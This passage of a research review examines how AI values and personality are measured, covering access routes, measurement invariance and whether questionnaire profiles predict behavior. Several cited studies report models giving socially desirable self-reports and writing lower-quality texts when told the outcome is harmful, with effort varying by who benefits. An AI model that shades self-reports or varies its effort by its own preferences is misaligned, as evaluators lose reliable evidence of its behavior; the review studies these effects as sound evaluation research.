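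### How the access route changes the result

Mazeika and colleagues interpreted letter habits as an expression of indifference. If indifference explained the locks in Opus and DeepSeek, the locks should stay much the same when the same model answers the same dilemmas. Won and colleagues tested this by repeating the questions through different access routes. They had first queried the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program and DeepSeek through a program with a small output budget. They then queried the models directly through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), with and without step-by-step reasoning.

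| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked share | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty answers without a reasoning budget. Its change from 0.06 to 0.63 is the largest. An auditor would have found almost no preferences using the original program, but fairly decisive choices using the API with reasoning.

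The results for Opus show that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Its extremity nearly doubled when only the program changed, with reasoning off both times. Enabling reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas slightly, from 7 to 4, and Opus used reasoning in only 17.6% of its answers even at the highest setting. Won and colleagues claim that the low scores in the first column are not evidence of neutrality, but they do not claim that the last column contains the models' true values.

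Anthropic's program may affect answers through its system prompt, the background instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Adding a general agent-style system prompt to direct API queries moved the average share of answers favoring a given value by 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, so such instructions can change a profile. However, the added prompt did not reproduce the profile from Anthropic's program, and the exact cause of the difference between the program and direct API profiles remains unknown.

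Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the researcher accesses it. Through the API, Opus refused to reply with a single letter in 74 of 720 answers, sometimes explaining that one letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. It never refused through Anthropic's program. In a separate run, adding the agent-style prompt reduced refusals from 85 to zero. A dataset may therefore contain no refusals because of instructions the researcher did not write.

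Refusals can create a false position lock. The original software for reading answers accepted any A or B in a reply. On a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The software extracted a letter from these replies anyway, so the dilemma looked locked. When the researchers accepted only replies that began with A or B, the lock disappeared. They could find the mistake because they had saved the full replies.

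### Disagreements that survive

A position lock can hide a disagreement between two models, but it can hardly create one. If one model favors honesty 90% of the time and another 20%, they are on opposite sides of 50%. A fully locked model stays at 50%, so it cannot be on the opposite side from another model. Won and colleagues therefore trust differences in direction more than differences in how far models are from 50%. To exclude near-ties, they count a disagreement only if both models are more than 10 percentage points from 50%.

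By this standard, Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, and Grok-3 and Haiku disagreed on 8. Opus and Sonnet seemed to disagree on 7, but only 2 of those met the standard. DeepSeek disagreed with no other model in the original data, but it was locked on every dilemma, so this result can't show whether it shares the other models' values. The number of disagreements is therefore best read as a minimum when either model has many locks.

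The option a model favors can still change with the access route. Opus's favored option changed on 4 of the 18 dilemmas when the researchers switched from Anthropic's program to the API. The original data came from different programs for different developers' models, so some apparent disagreements between developers could come from the programs. The programs are less likely to explain the results for Grok-3 and GPT-5.5. The researchers queried Grok-3 directly through xAI's API, and GPT-5.5's choices shifted by an average of only 0.008 between its original program and OpenAI's API.

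## Whether a test measures the same thing in every model

Two models may get equal scores without having equal values, even when they answer the same questions through the same access route, with no refusals or position locks. For example, one model may take "It is important to follow rules" to be about laws, and the other to be about a user's instructions. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a questionnaire in several countries, and they have developed tests for it.

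### Four levels of measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the definition that Meredith published in 1993. A test is measurement invariant if, for every answer $x$, trait level $y$ and group $g$,

$$F(x\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(x\mid \xi=y)$$

where $\xi$ is the trait and $F$ is the distribution of answers. In other words, once we know a respondent's level of the trait, knowing the group tells us nothing more about how the respondent will answer.

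To test this, researchers usually assume that the answer to an item depends on the trait in a straight line:

$$x=\tau+\lambda\xi+\varepsilon$$

The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, the loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers check for invariance in four steps, each stricter than the last.

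| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Which traits the test distinguishes, but not scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Changes in a trait and its relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | The spread and reliability of raw scores |

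To claim that one model values honesty more than another is to compare levels of a trait, which requires scalar invariance. Suppose two models both have a trait level of 2 and a loading of 0.5, but their intercepts are 3.0 and 3.6. Ignoring the residual, the first scores 3.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.0 and the second scores 4.6. The scores differ by 0.6 even though the trait levels are equal. If further training raised the trait to 3 in both models, both scores would rise by 0.5, to 4.5 and 5.1, so equal loadings are enough to compare changes.

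Response bias is one reason intercepts can differ, because it adds the same amount to all of a model's answers.

At each step, researchers force the relevant numbers to be equal across groups and see how much worse the equations fit. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows the CFI to fall by less than 0.02 for metric invariance (equal loadings) and by less than 0.01 for scalar invariance (equal intercepts). *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI was 0.954 with the same structure. It fell by 0.001 to 0.953 with equal loadings, then by 0.021 to 0.932 with equal intercepts. The second fall exceeds the 0.01 threshold, so a difference between the average scores of the simulated men and women could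 come from the test.

The result can also depend on how researchers define the trait. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI among people in nine countries. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.015 when the analysis treated support as one trait, but by only 0.009 when it treated support as two.

### Differential item functioning

The same problem can occur in a single test item, where it is called differential item functioning. An item has it if respondents from different groups tend to answer differently even when they have the same level of the trait. For example, if two equally honest models score 0.6 apart on one item of a four-item test and the same on the other three, their average scores differ by 0.15.

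A difference in raw answers does not show that an item works differently in two groups, because the groups may differ in the trait itself. Shao and colleagues do not make this claim about the differences they found between Chinese and English items, because they did not hold the trait constant. Doing so requires anchor items, which work the same way in both groups. But if every item has a loading of 0.5 and an intercept that is 0.6 higher for one model, that model's answers will look exactly as if its trait level were 1.2 higher, and no invariance test can distinguish the two cases. Reverse-keyed items help if the shift comes from response bias, but not if it comes from social desirability.

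Even questions with a correct answer can function differently after translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English benchmark questions with their translations. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU functioned differently. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. Values questionnaires have no answer key, so a similar shift would be harder to notice.

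Model judges can also differ in how they apply individual items. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models used ten items to rate possible hate speech. For 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences at the usual 5% level. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected. A shift that all models share distorts comparisons with people more than comparisons between models.

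Other shifts are specific to one model. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) had models fill in missing answers from a human survey. When the analysis worked, the completed data had a similar structure to the human data, but each model systematically rated some items too high or too low. Models can therefore reproduce how items group together and still have different intercepts.

A test may measure different things in different models if some have memorized the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found strong signs that their training data included the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. A model that has memorized how an item is scored may answer it differently from an equally honest model that has not.

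### Personality tests on language models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, were among the first to check whether a personality test has the same structure in models as in people. On a 50-item questionnaire, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all tended to agree with statements that contradict each other. GPT-4 did so more than 89% of people did, which is high but within the human range.

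The researchers then had each model complete the 60-item Big Five Inventory–2 100 times in each of several conditions. In most conditions, the model played characters from short descriptions, such as a vegan who practices yoga and works in marketing. In people, the items form five groups, one per trait, but no model reproduced this pattern. The five-trait equations fit the models' answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of at most 0.58, far below the accepted minimum of 0.95. Yet Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently related items are answered, was as high as 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. A high alpha therefore did not show that the items measured the intended traits.

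Sühr and colleagues conclude that the test is not invariant between people and models. They could not test whether loadings and intercepts were equal, because the equations did not fit even when each model was analyzed separately. However, the same five-trait analysis also fit people's answers to a similar questionnaire poorly, with a CFI of 0.71, which makes the contrast between people and models less clear. In the paper that introduced the test, Soto and John divided each trait into three parts and added a factor for agreeing with everything, and this version fit people's answers acceptably or nearly so. When Sühr and colleagues tried it on the models' answers, it produced no solution. Their study is also weakened by its personas, which mostly described jobs and hobbies and so may not have differed much on the Big Five.

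In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues generalize this finding. They argue that because researchers calibrate a test on a particular population, a model's score on a human test does not measure a human trait unless researchers validate the test for models. Similarly, a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their example is an item about being "inventive", which had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among people, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. Across 100 repetitions with GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. But the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between one model's repeated answers. The item could measure open-mindedness well and still have a low loading, because the model's open-mindedness may not change from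 one repetition to the next. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the test's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

### Six models and a questionnaire about humor

*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) also used repeated answers. Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, each completed the 32-item Humor Styles Questionnaire 1,000 times. The questionnaire measures affiliative, self-enhancing, aggressive and self-defeating humor. The prompts included the model's previous five questions and answers but no persona.

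For each model, Münker calculated the correlation between every pair of items and treated the resulting 496 numbers as the model's fingerprint. He compared fingerprints using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. Random groups of 100 people had an average similarity of 0.82 with one another, while the similarities between models and people ranged from −0.07 to 0.16. A separate analysis found the expected four groups of items in people but between two and eight in the models. It could not include the two Llama models because they gave the same answer every time to some items.

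Münker concludes that models represent humor in a fundamentally different way from people, but the study's design cannot support such a broad claim. If a model answers every item in a separate conversation, its answer to one item in a given run cannot influence its answer to another, so the items correlate only by chance, even if the model strongly favors one style of humor. In the main experiment, only the history of the five previous answers could make the items correlate. When Münker removed that history, the highest similarity to people fell from 0.16 to 0.01.

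The similarities between models range from −0.05 to 0.09, which is also close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated lists of 496 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.045 of zero. Münker found that some models resembled models from other families more than their own relatives, but differences this small are weak evidence of any pattern. He also did not check whether two halves of one model's runs resembled each other the way the groups of people did. Without this check, we can't tell whether the correlations are stable enough to be a fingerprint.

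### Who counts as a respondent

These problems arise because invariance tests compare groups, and a model is only one respondent. In the position paper, Sühr and colleagues define the loading as

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

If a model's trait level doesn't vary, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ is zero and the loading is undefined. Researchers therefore need respondents with different levels of the trait, which they can get in several ways.

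| Respondents | What varies between them | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Random choices during sampling | The trait changes from one run to the next |
| Paraphrased prompts | Wording | Wording changes the trait, not just how the model reads or rates the items |
| Persona prompts | The character the model plays | The items work the same way for these characters as for the model's default answers |
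| Separate models | Training | The models are similar enough to form one population, and there are enough independent ones |

Repeated samples are useful for measuring reliability, but *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) notes that in its own study they show how repeatable a model's answers are, not how stable the order of the items is across people. Paraphrases have a similar limitation. A value should hold across wordings, so if the answers change when only the wording does, the change is more likely to be in $\tau$ or $\varepsilon$ than in the value.

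*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave six models a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire under five different prompts, with 300 runs per model. The 300 runs are not 300 independent respondents, and researchers who pool them across prompts may mistake an effect of the prompt for a relationship between values.

Personas produce much more variation in the trait, so Serapio-García and colleagues could run their checks on 1,250 simulated respondents. But two models might play an honest character equally well and still use the scale differently when they describe themselves.

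*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects factor analysis and invariance tests for personas. It argues that these tests are extremely sensitive even to differences between human groups, and that failing them is not evidence of how well or badly a model can simulate a personality. This defense is reasonable for judging how convincing a character is, but much weaker for comparing scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats invariance as a formal requirement whenever researchers interpret a difference in average scores as a real difference in the trait.

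Using separate models as respondents comes closest to addressing how models differ, but it is difficult to get enough of them. Comparing Claude with GPT models would need many models of each, and models from the same developer are not independent.

### Comparisons between models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave models from 17 developers a questionnaire about behavior typical of chatbots, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. In the factor analysis, Contreras weighted the repetitions so that each model counted only once.

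The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras removed each developer's models in turn to check whether any single developer was responsible for this structure. Between 90 and 100% of the items stayed with their original factor. The exception was verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. These results suggest that most of the structure holds across developers, but they do not show that loadings or intercepts are equal. Four models are too few respondents to analyze a developer separately. The overall fit was also poor, with a CFI of 0.646.

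The Big Five did worse among the 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?*. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so the test hardly distinguished them. Instruction tuning may be one reason, because it moved base models' scores toward socially desirable answers. If some models have received more of this training than others, scores on several traits will rise and fall together across models.

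Personas allow direct comparisons between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave four models information about real people, including their earlier survey answers, and asked the models to complete personality questionnaires as those people. They checked whether the questionnaire items formed the same groups in each model and whether each item was connected to its group equally strongly across models. These checks are network versions of configural and metric invariance. The groupings in different models became more alike when the prompts contained more information about the person, so part of that agreement may come from the prompts rather than from any similarity between the models.

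More than half of the items on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire had significantly different loadings for models than for people, as did fewer than half of the items on a 60-item questionnaire. Zhang and Ma did not test scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. They argue that it would fail even if the structure were the same, because models use a narrower range of answers than people. This is a good reason to study structure separately, but also a reason not to compare average scores.

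Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the structure itself can depend on the model. For each of 37 models, they compared the item loadings on a work engagement questionnaire with those of real employees. For 10 models, the resemblance was no greater than random shuffling of the items could produce. A ranking of all 37 by engagement would therefore include models whose answers may not measure engagement.

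### Questionnaires about values

There is less evidence on values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites two studies of people that found metric invariance across countries for a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. This supports comparing how values relate to one another in different countries, but not comparing average levels of a value. These studies also cannot show that the questionnaire works the same way in models.

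*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence on whether models' values are structured like humans'. It derived five value factors from models' own answers and correlated them with Schwartz's values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking correlated at 0.60 with self-direction and 0.58 with stimulation, but at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. Schwartz's theory of human values also places self-direction and stimulation opposite security and conformity, so models seem to share this part of the human structure. Rationality did not correlate at 0.5 or more with any of Schwartz's values, so his list may miss something on which models differ.

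These correlations compare final scores and don't test whether the items' loadings and intercepts are the same across models. No study seems to have established this property, called scalar invariance, between language models for a values questionnaire. Claims that one model scores higher than another on benevolence or power therefore rest on the untested assumption that the questionnaire works the same way in both.

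### When partial invariance is enough

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that exact invariance is rare even among people, and that many useful comparisons do not need it. Researchers need comparable loadings, but not equal intercepts, to find out whether cautious personas also score higher on conformity in each of two models. The same is true for comparing how much two models change after similar training, provided each model's own intercepts stay the same during the training. That may not happen, because training can alter response habits.

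Average levels can sometimes be compared with partial scalar invariance, where most items work the same way across models and researchers drop the rest or give them separate intercepts. This requires good anchor items. Zhang and Ma point out that dropping items narrows what the test covers. If the faulty items in an honesty test are the ones about white lies, the score no longer covers white lies once they are dropped.

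Researchers can also drop whole groups from a comparison. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* tried this with countries, testing for invariance only among those where the expected structure fit. The equivalent for language models would be to leave out any model whose answers lack the expected structure. This would make the comparison fairer but limit it to the remaining models.

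A large score gap between two models can still be informative when invariance is only approximate. Suppose a test has ten items, each with a loading of 0.5 in both models. Five are anchors with the same intercept in both models, and the intercepts of the other five differ by at most 0.6. Those five items can then change the gap in average score by at most 0.3, so they could account for all of a gap of 0.2. If the gap is 1.0, at least 0.7 remains after allowing for them, which corresponds to a trait difference of at least 1.4 (0.7 divided by the loading of 0.5).

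Ranking models is easier than measuring them exactly. In the position paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably, at least when the models had the same training data. A stable ranking is weaker evidence for values, because the intercepts can be as stable as the trait. In the earlier example, the model that scored 4.6 would rank above the one that scored 4.0 every time, even though both have the same level of the trait.

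Researchers need invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in every model, when they combine many choices into a score and treat a difference in scores as a difference in honesty. They don't need it to compare particular choices. If one model recommends telling a friend the truth and another recommends lying, they have given different advice regardless of what the questionnaire measures.

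## Whether a profile carries over to other behavior

Knowing what a model advised in one case is most useful if it helps predict what the model will do in the next. For example, a model that values honesty should favor it both on a questionnaire and when helping a user with an awkward email, even though the user never mentions honesty.

A model's results on two questionnaires can agree just because the same response bias affects both. Agreement between its questionnaire results and its behavior in an everyday task is therefore better evidence of a value.

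### Questionnaires and everyday answers

Song and colleagues made this comparison with the questionnaires and the 520 prepared answers described earlier. Their eight open models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The average rank correlations were:

| Comparison | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
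| Longer questionnaire and prepared answers | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Across individual models, the second correlation for values ranged from 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model to −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. For traits, it ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, but the result for any single model is weak evidence because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of only five traits has a standard deviation of 0.5.

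Even a high correlation between a model's questionnaire results and its answer-based profile would not show that the questionnaire captures what is distinctive about that model. Benevolence came first in seven of the eight answer-based profiles. If most models also rank it near the top in the questionnaire, the two rankings will partly match regardless of how the models differ. Researchers could check this by comparing each model's questionnaire results with the other models' answer-based profiles. If the results match those profiles as well as they match the model's own, they are not specific to that model.

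The answer-based scores also depend on the length of the answer. If the average log-probability per token is −1.5, an answer of 100 tokens scores −150 and one of 120 tokens scores −180. All eight models scored the same answers, so a difference in length between the benevolent and the hedonistic answers would shift every profile in the same direction.

To check this, Song and colleagues divided each score by the number of tokens. Agreement with the longer questionnaire fell from 0.31 to −0.04 for values and from 0.26 to 0.17 for traits. The gap between the methods remained, but the modest agreement on values disappeared. Dividing by length can also bias the scores, because later words in a long answer are often easier to predict. If the prepared answers were of equal length, researchers wouldn't have to choose between the two scores.

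The prepared answers may also be unlike what some of the models would write. For each question, Song and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and ranked them by probability with the five prepared ones. Across all models, the best prepared answer had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models its median rank was 11, below all ten of the model's own answers. The Gemma profiles therefore depend on comparisons between texts these models would rarely produce.

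Data from people give some reason to expect a link between the two methods. Participants rated an answer as closer to their own thoughts when its values matched their questionnaire profile. The effect was statistically clear but small, with a partial correlation of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits. These correlations are for single ratings, and averaging many ratings would probably strengthen the link.

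### Recognizable questions and desirable answers

Song and colleagues suspect that models answer questionnaires consistently because it is obvious what the items test. For example, "has a forgiving nature" is clearly about agreeableness. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires, but 0.09 for the prepared answers. Part of this gap comes from the labels, because those for the prepared answers were based on correlations in people's ratings rather than on what the text says.

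To test the explanation more directly, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking when others have nothing left to say. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which trait or value an item was about.

| | Original items | Rewritten items | Expected by chance |
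|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| Values | 53% | 43% | 23% |

The drop for the Big Five appeared in all eight models, while the drop for values appeared in five and could be due to chance. Rewriting also brought the questionnaires closer to the answer-based profiles, so recognition probably accounts for some of the consistency. But the new items are also narrower, and a talkative person may not keep talking after everyone else has finished. Giving both versions to people would show how much consistency the rewriting itself removes.

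Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the share for the original value items from 42% to 61% but left it at about 45% for the rewritten ones. All four pairs followed this pattern, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Tuning also raised questionnaire scores for prosocial values in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching answer-based scores rose in 7 and fell in 5. Developers who track only the questionnaires could conclude that training had made a model kinder when its everyday answers had changed in some other way.

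Recognizing a survey matters most if it leads models to give the answer that looks best. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2. Telling a model that it was completing a personality survey moved its answers toward the desirable end of each trait. Asking five questions at once had a similar effect, presumably because they make the survey easier to recognize. The bias was stronger in the larger and more recent models.

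The models in the 2024 experiment are now old. The recognition scores from Song and colleagues show that newer open models can identify what a questionnaire tests when asked, but not whether they notice it unprompted or whether noticing changes their answers. Repeating the 2024 experiment on current models would test both.

Desirability explains at most part of the gap between the two methods. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which models avoided reporting less desirable values such as hedonism but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. If desirability explained the whole gap, both power and hedonism should have risen in the Song study when the researchers moved from the questionnaire to everyday answers. Power rose in all eight models, but hedonism fell in all eight.

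Okada and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of the better-looking answer. They had nine models play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles under the honest and good-impression instructions described earlier. For each trait, the size of the distortion is

$$d=\frac{\text{average of }(\theta_{\text{good}}-\theta_{\text{honest}})}{\text{standard deviation of }(\theta_{\text{good}}-\theta_{\text{honest}})}$$

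where $\theta$ is a character's estimated trait level under each instruction. The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive $d$ always means a shift toward the more desirable answer.

Rating scales produced large distortions. The researchers then built 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The two statements in each pair were almost equally desirable, with an average gap of 0.03 on a nine-point scale, and a model had to say which one fit the character better. This greatly reduced the distortion while largely preserving the characters' intended profiles. A values test could do the same by pairing statements about honesty and loyalty that sound equally admirable.

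### What persona prompts reveal

The Okada study measured how well a model maintains a character when asked to look good, so its results depend on the model's skill at role-play as well as on any character it has by default. Both influences complicate every study that uses persona prompts.

Song and colleagues tested whether a persona carries over from questionnaires to everyday answers. They gave seven of their models eight demographic personas, such as a woman, a left-wing person or someone aged 80 or over. They compared the change in each value profile with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the prepared answers.

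The high figure for the questionnaire may reflect exaggerated stereotypes rather than realistic role-play. Relative to the spread of each profile, the questionnaire shifts were three to three and a half times as large as the human differences. For example, a model may exaggerate the tendency of older people to value tradition.

The near-zero figure for everyday answers combines a similarity of −0.59 for men with one of 0.62 for women. Men and women must differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so these opposite figures would arise if both personas moved the model's answers in roughly the same direction. Adding a persona would then change the answers, but the described person's gender would hardly matter. This supports the researchers' conclusion that personas do not carry over. However, GPT-4o had written all the prepared answers, and a model writing freely in character might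 show more carryover.

*Randomness, Not Representation*, an MIT study, found similar limits in five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 180 opinion questions as if they were people from 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. With automatically optimized prompts that included sample answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. This drop suggests that the first figure reflects the prompt as much as the models. The comparison may also be too strict, because a country's figures summarize many people and so tend to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model picks one answer per question.

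A model's failure to play a persona is not direct evidence of its default character. Suppose a model told to play a ruthless manager still gives gentle advice. It may have a strong tendency toward gentleness, or it may not know how a ruthless manager would talk. Asking the same model to predict the manager's advice would help distinguish these explanations. If it predicts harsh advice but writes gentle advice in the role, ignorance is unlikely to explain the gentle advice.

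When a model successfully adopts a persona, its answers show the range of behavior it can produce rather than how it behaves by default. Answers given without a persona are better evidence of its default behavior, provided that nothing else in the prompt suggests a role. In the MIT study, models compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Describing the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

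### Test scores and practical tasks

Everyday answers prepared by someone else still differ from ordinary use. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared questionnaires with text that models wrote themselves. They gave 17 models three established tests and matched each test with a practical task.

| Trait | Task | What the task score measures |
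|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for a man and a woman | How unevenly stereotyped words appear |
| Racism | Recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users | The gap in the neighborhoods' socioeconomic advantages |
| Morality | Giving advice on dilemmas | How often the advice supports a principle such as loyalty |

The questionnaires looked fairly sound when compared with one another. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as theory predicts. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did. They were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

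Across 16 models (the researchers excluded one that did not follow the task instructions), questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with scores on the practical tasks, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

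Capability may explain part of the result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users rose with model size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. The gap was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model, which has 1 billion parameters. A model can't steer white users toward the wealthy parts of Chicago if it can't identify them. Larger models are probably better at identifying both wealthy neighborhoods and acceptable questionnaire answers. That could produce a negative correlation without any difference in attitudes, though the biased recommendations would still harm users.

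The sexism score counts "communal" words, which stereotypes associate with women, and its list of them includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The phrase "her work" makes a letter count as more communal, while "his work" does not. This inflates one of the score's five word categories by an amount that depends on how often a model uses pronouns. The models' scores were also close enough, between 1.42 and 1.75, that small random changes could easily reorder them. Repeated runs of one model had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.14.

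These flaws weaken the claim that the questionnaires measure a model's attitudes inaccurately. They matter less to an employer who wants to know whether a low sexism score guarantees fair reference letters. The employer needs the test to predict how fair the letters will be, including any effects of the model's knowledge and style.

A profile can also fail to carry over because it covers too little. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, models answered a survey as if they were people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. When the researchers tried to recover the groups from only one or two dimensions, the result was close to random guessing. The same was true of survey data from people, so the problem with narrow profiles is a general one. The study also found instability that is more specific to models. Reversing the answer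 scale, or asking for words instead of numbers, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

### Preferences as incentives

A model might work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. It first fitted utilities to each model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889.

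The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese for imaginary competitions. The prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three model judges compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes. Other experiments used the same tasks and judges but changed a different part of the prompt.

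| First version compared with second | Wins for the first version | Clear improvement, out of 28 model–task combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| Described as "world-class" or as "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average effect of a few percentage points remains possible. A larger utility gap did not produce a larger difference in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better texts than having nothing at stake.

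The effort instructions worked, so the models were able to write better texts and the judges were able to recognize them. But a model can follow an instruction to try harder without having any preference about the outcome. The results for harmful outcomes are more relevant, because they show that a consequence mentioned in the prompt can affect the quality of the work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training.

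The study concludes that these preferences do not work as desires, and that a worrying preference found in this way is not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits the data for these tasks, but the second goes beyond the data, because a preference could influence what a model chooses without affecting how well it writes. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still work equally carefully for both. In addition, three of the four groups of outcomes concerned saving people or animals, so a model could have reason to do its best for both sponsors.

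A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires* raised the related objection that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The reply was that a more explicit prompt would reveal what the researchers wanted, and that models would act on the hint.

Studies of other behavior have found more carryover. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models on donation advice, refusals and task performance. The models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and fit their pattern of refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models working on an agentic task to generate a donation persisted for different lengths of time depending on who would receive it. The null result for writing quality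 therefore does not extend to all forms of effort.

The results for advice are more direct evidence about values. In the writing competitions, the model could write a better essay without giving up anything it valued. A stronger test would make the model choose between its preferred outcome and something else, such as finishing a user's task on time.

### Weak measures and values that depend on context

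Defenders of profiles can reply that low agreement may come from a poor second measure. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the values questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74, the correlation between its two versions. If the answer-based profile had a reliability of 0.5, perfect agreement would appear as a correlation of 0.61. The profile's reliability would have to be only 0.13 for perfect agreement to appear as the 0.31 that Song and colleagues observed.

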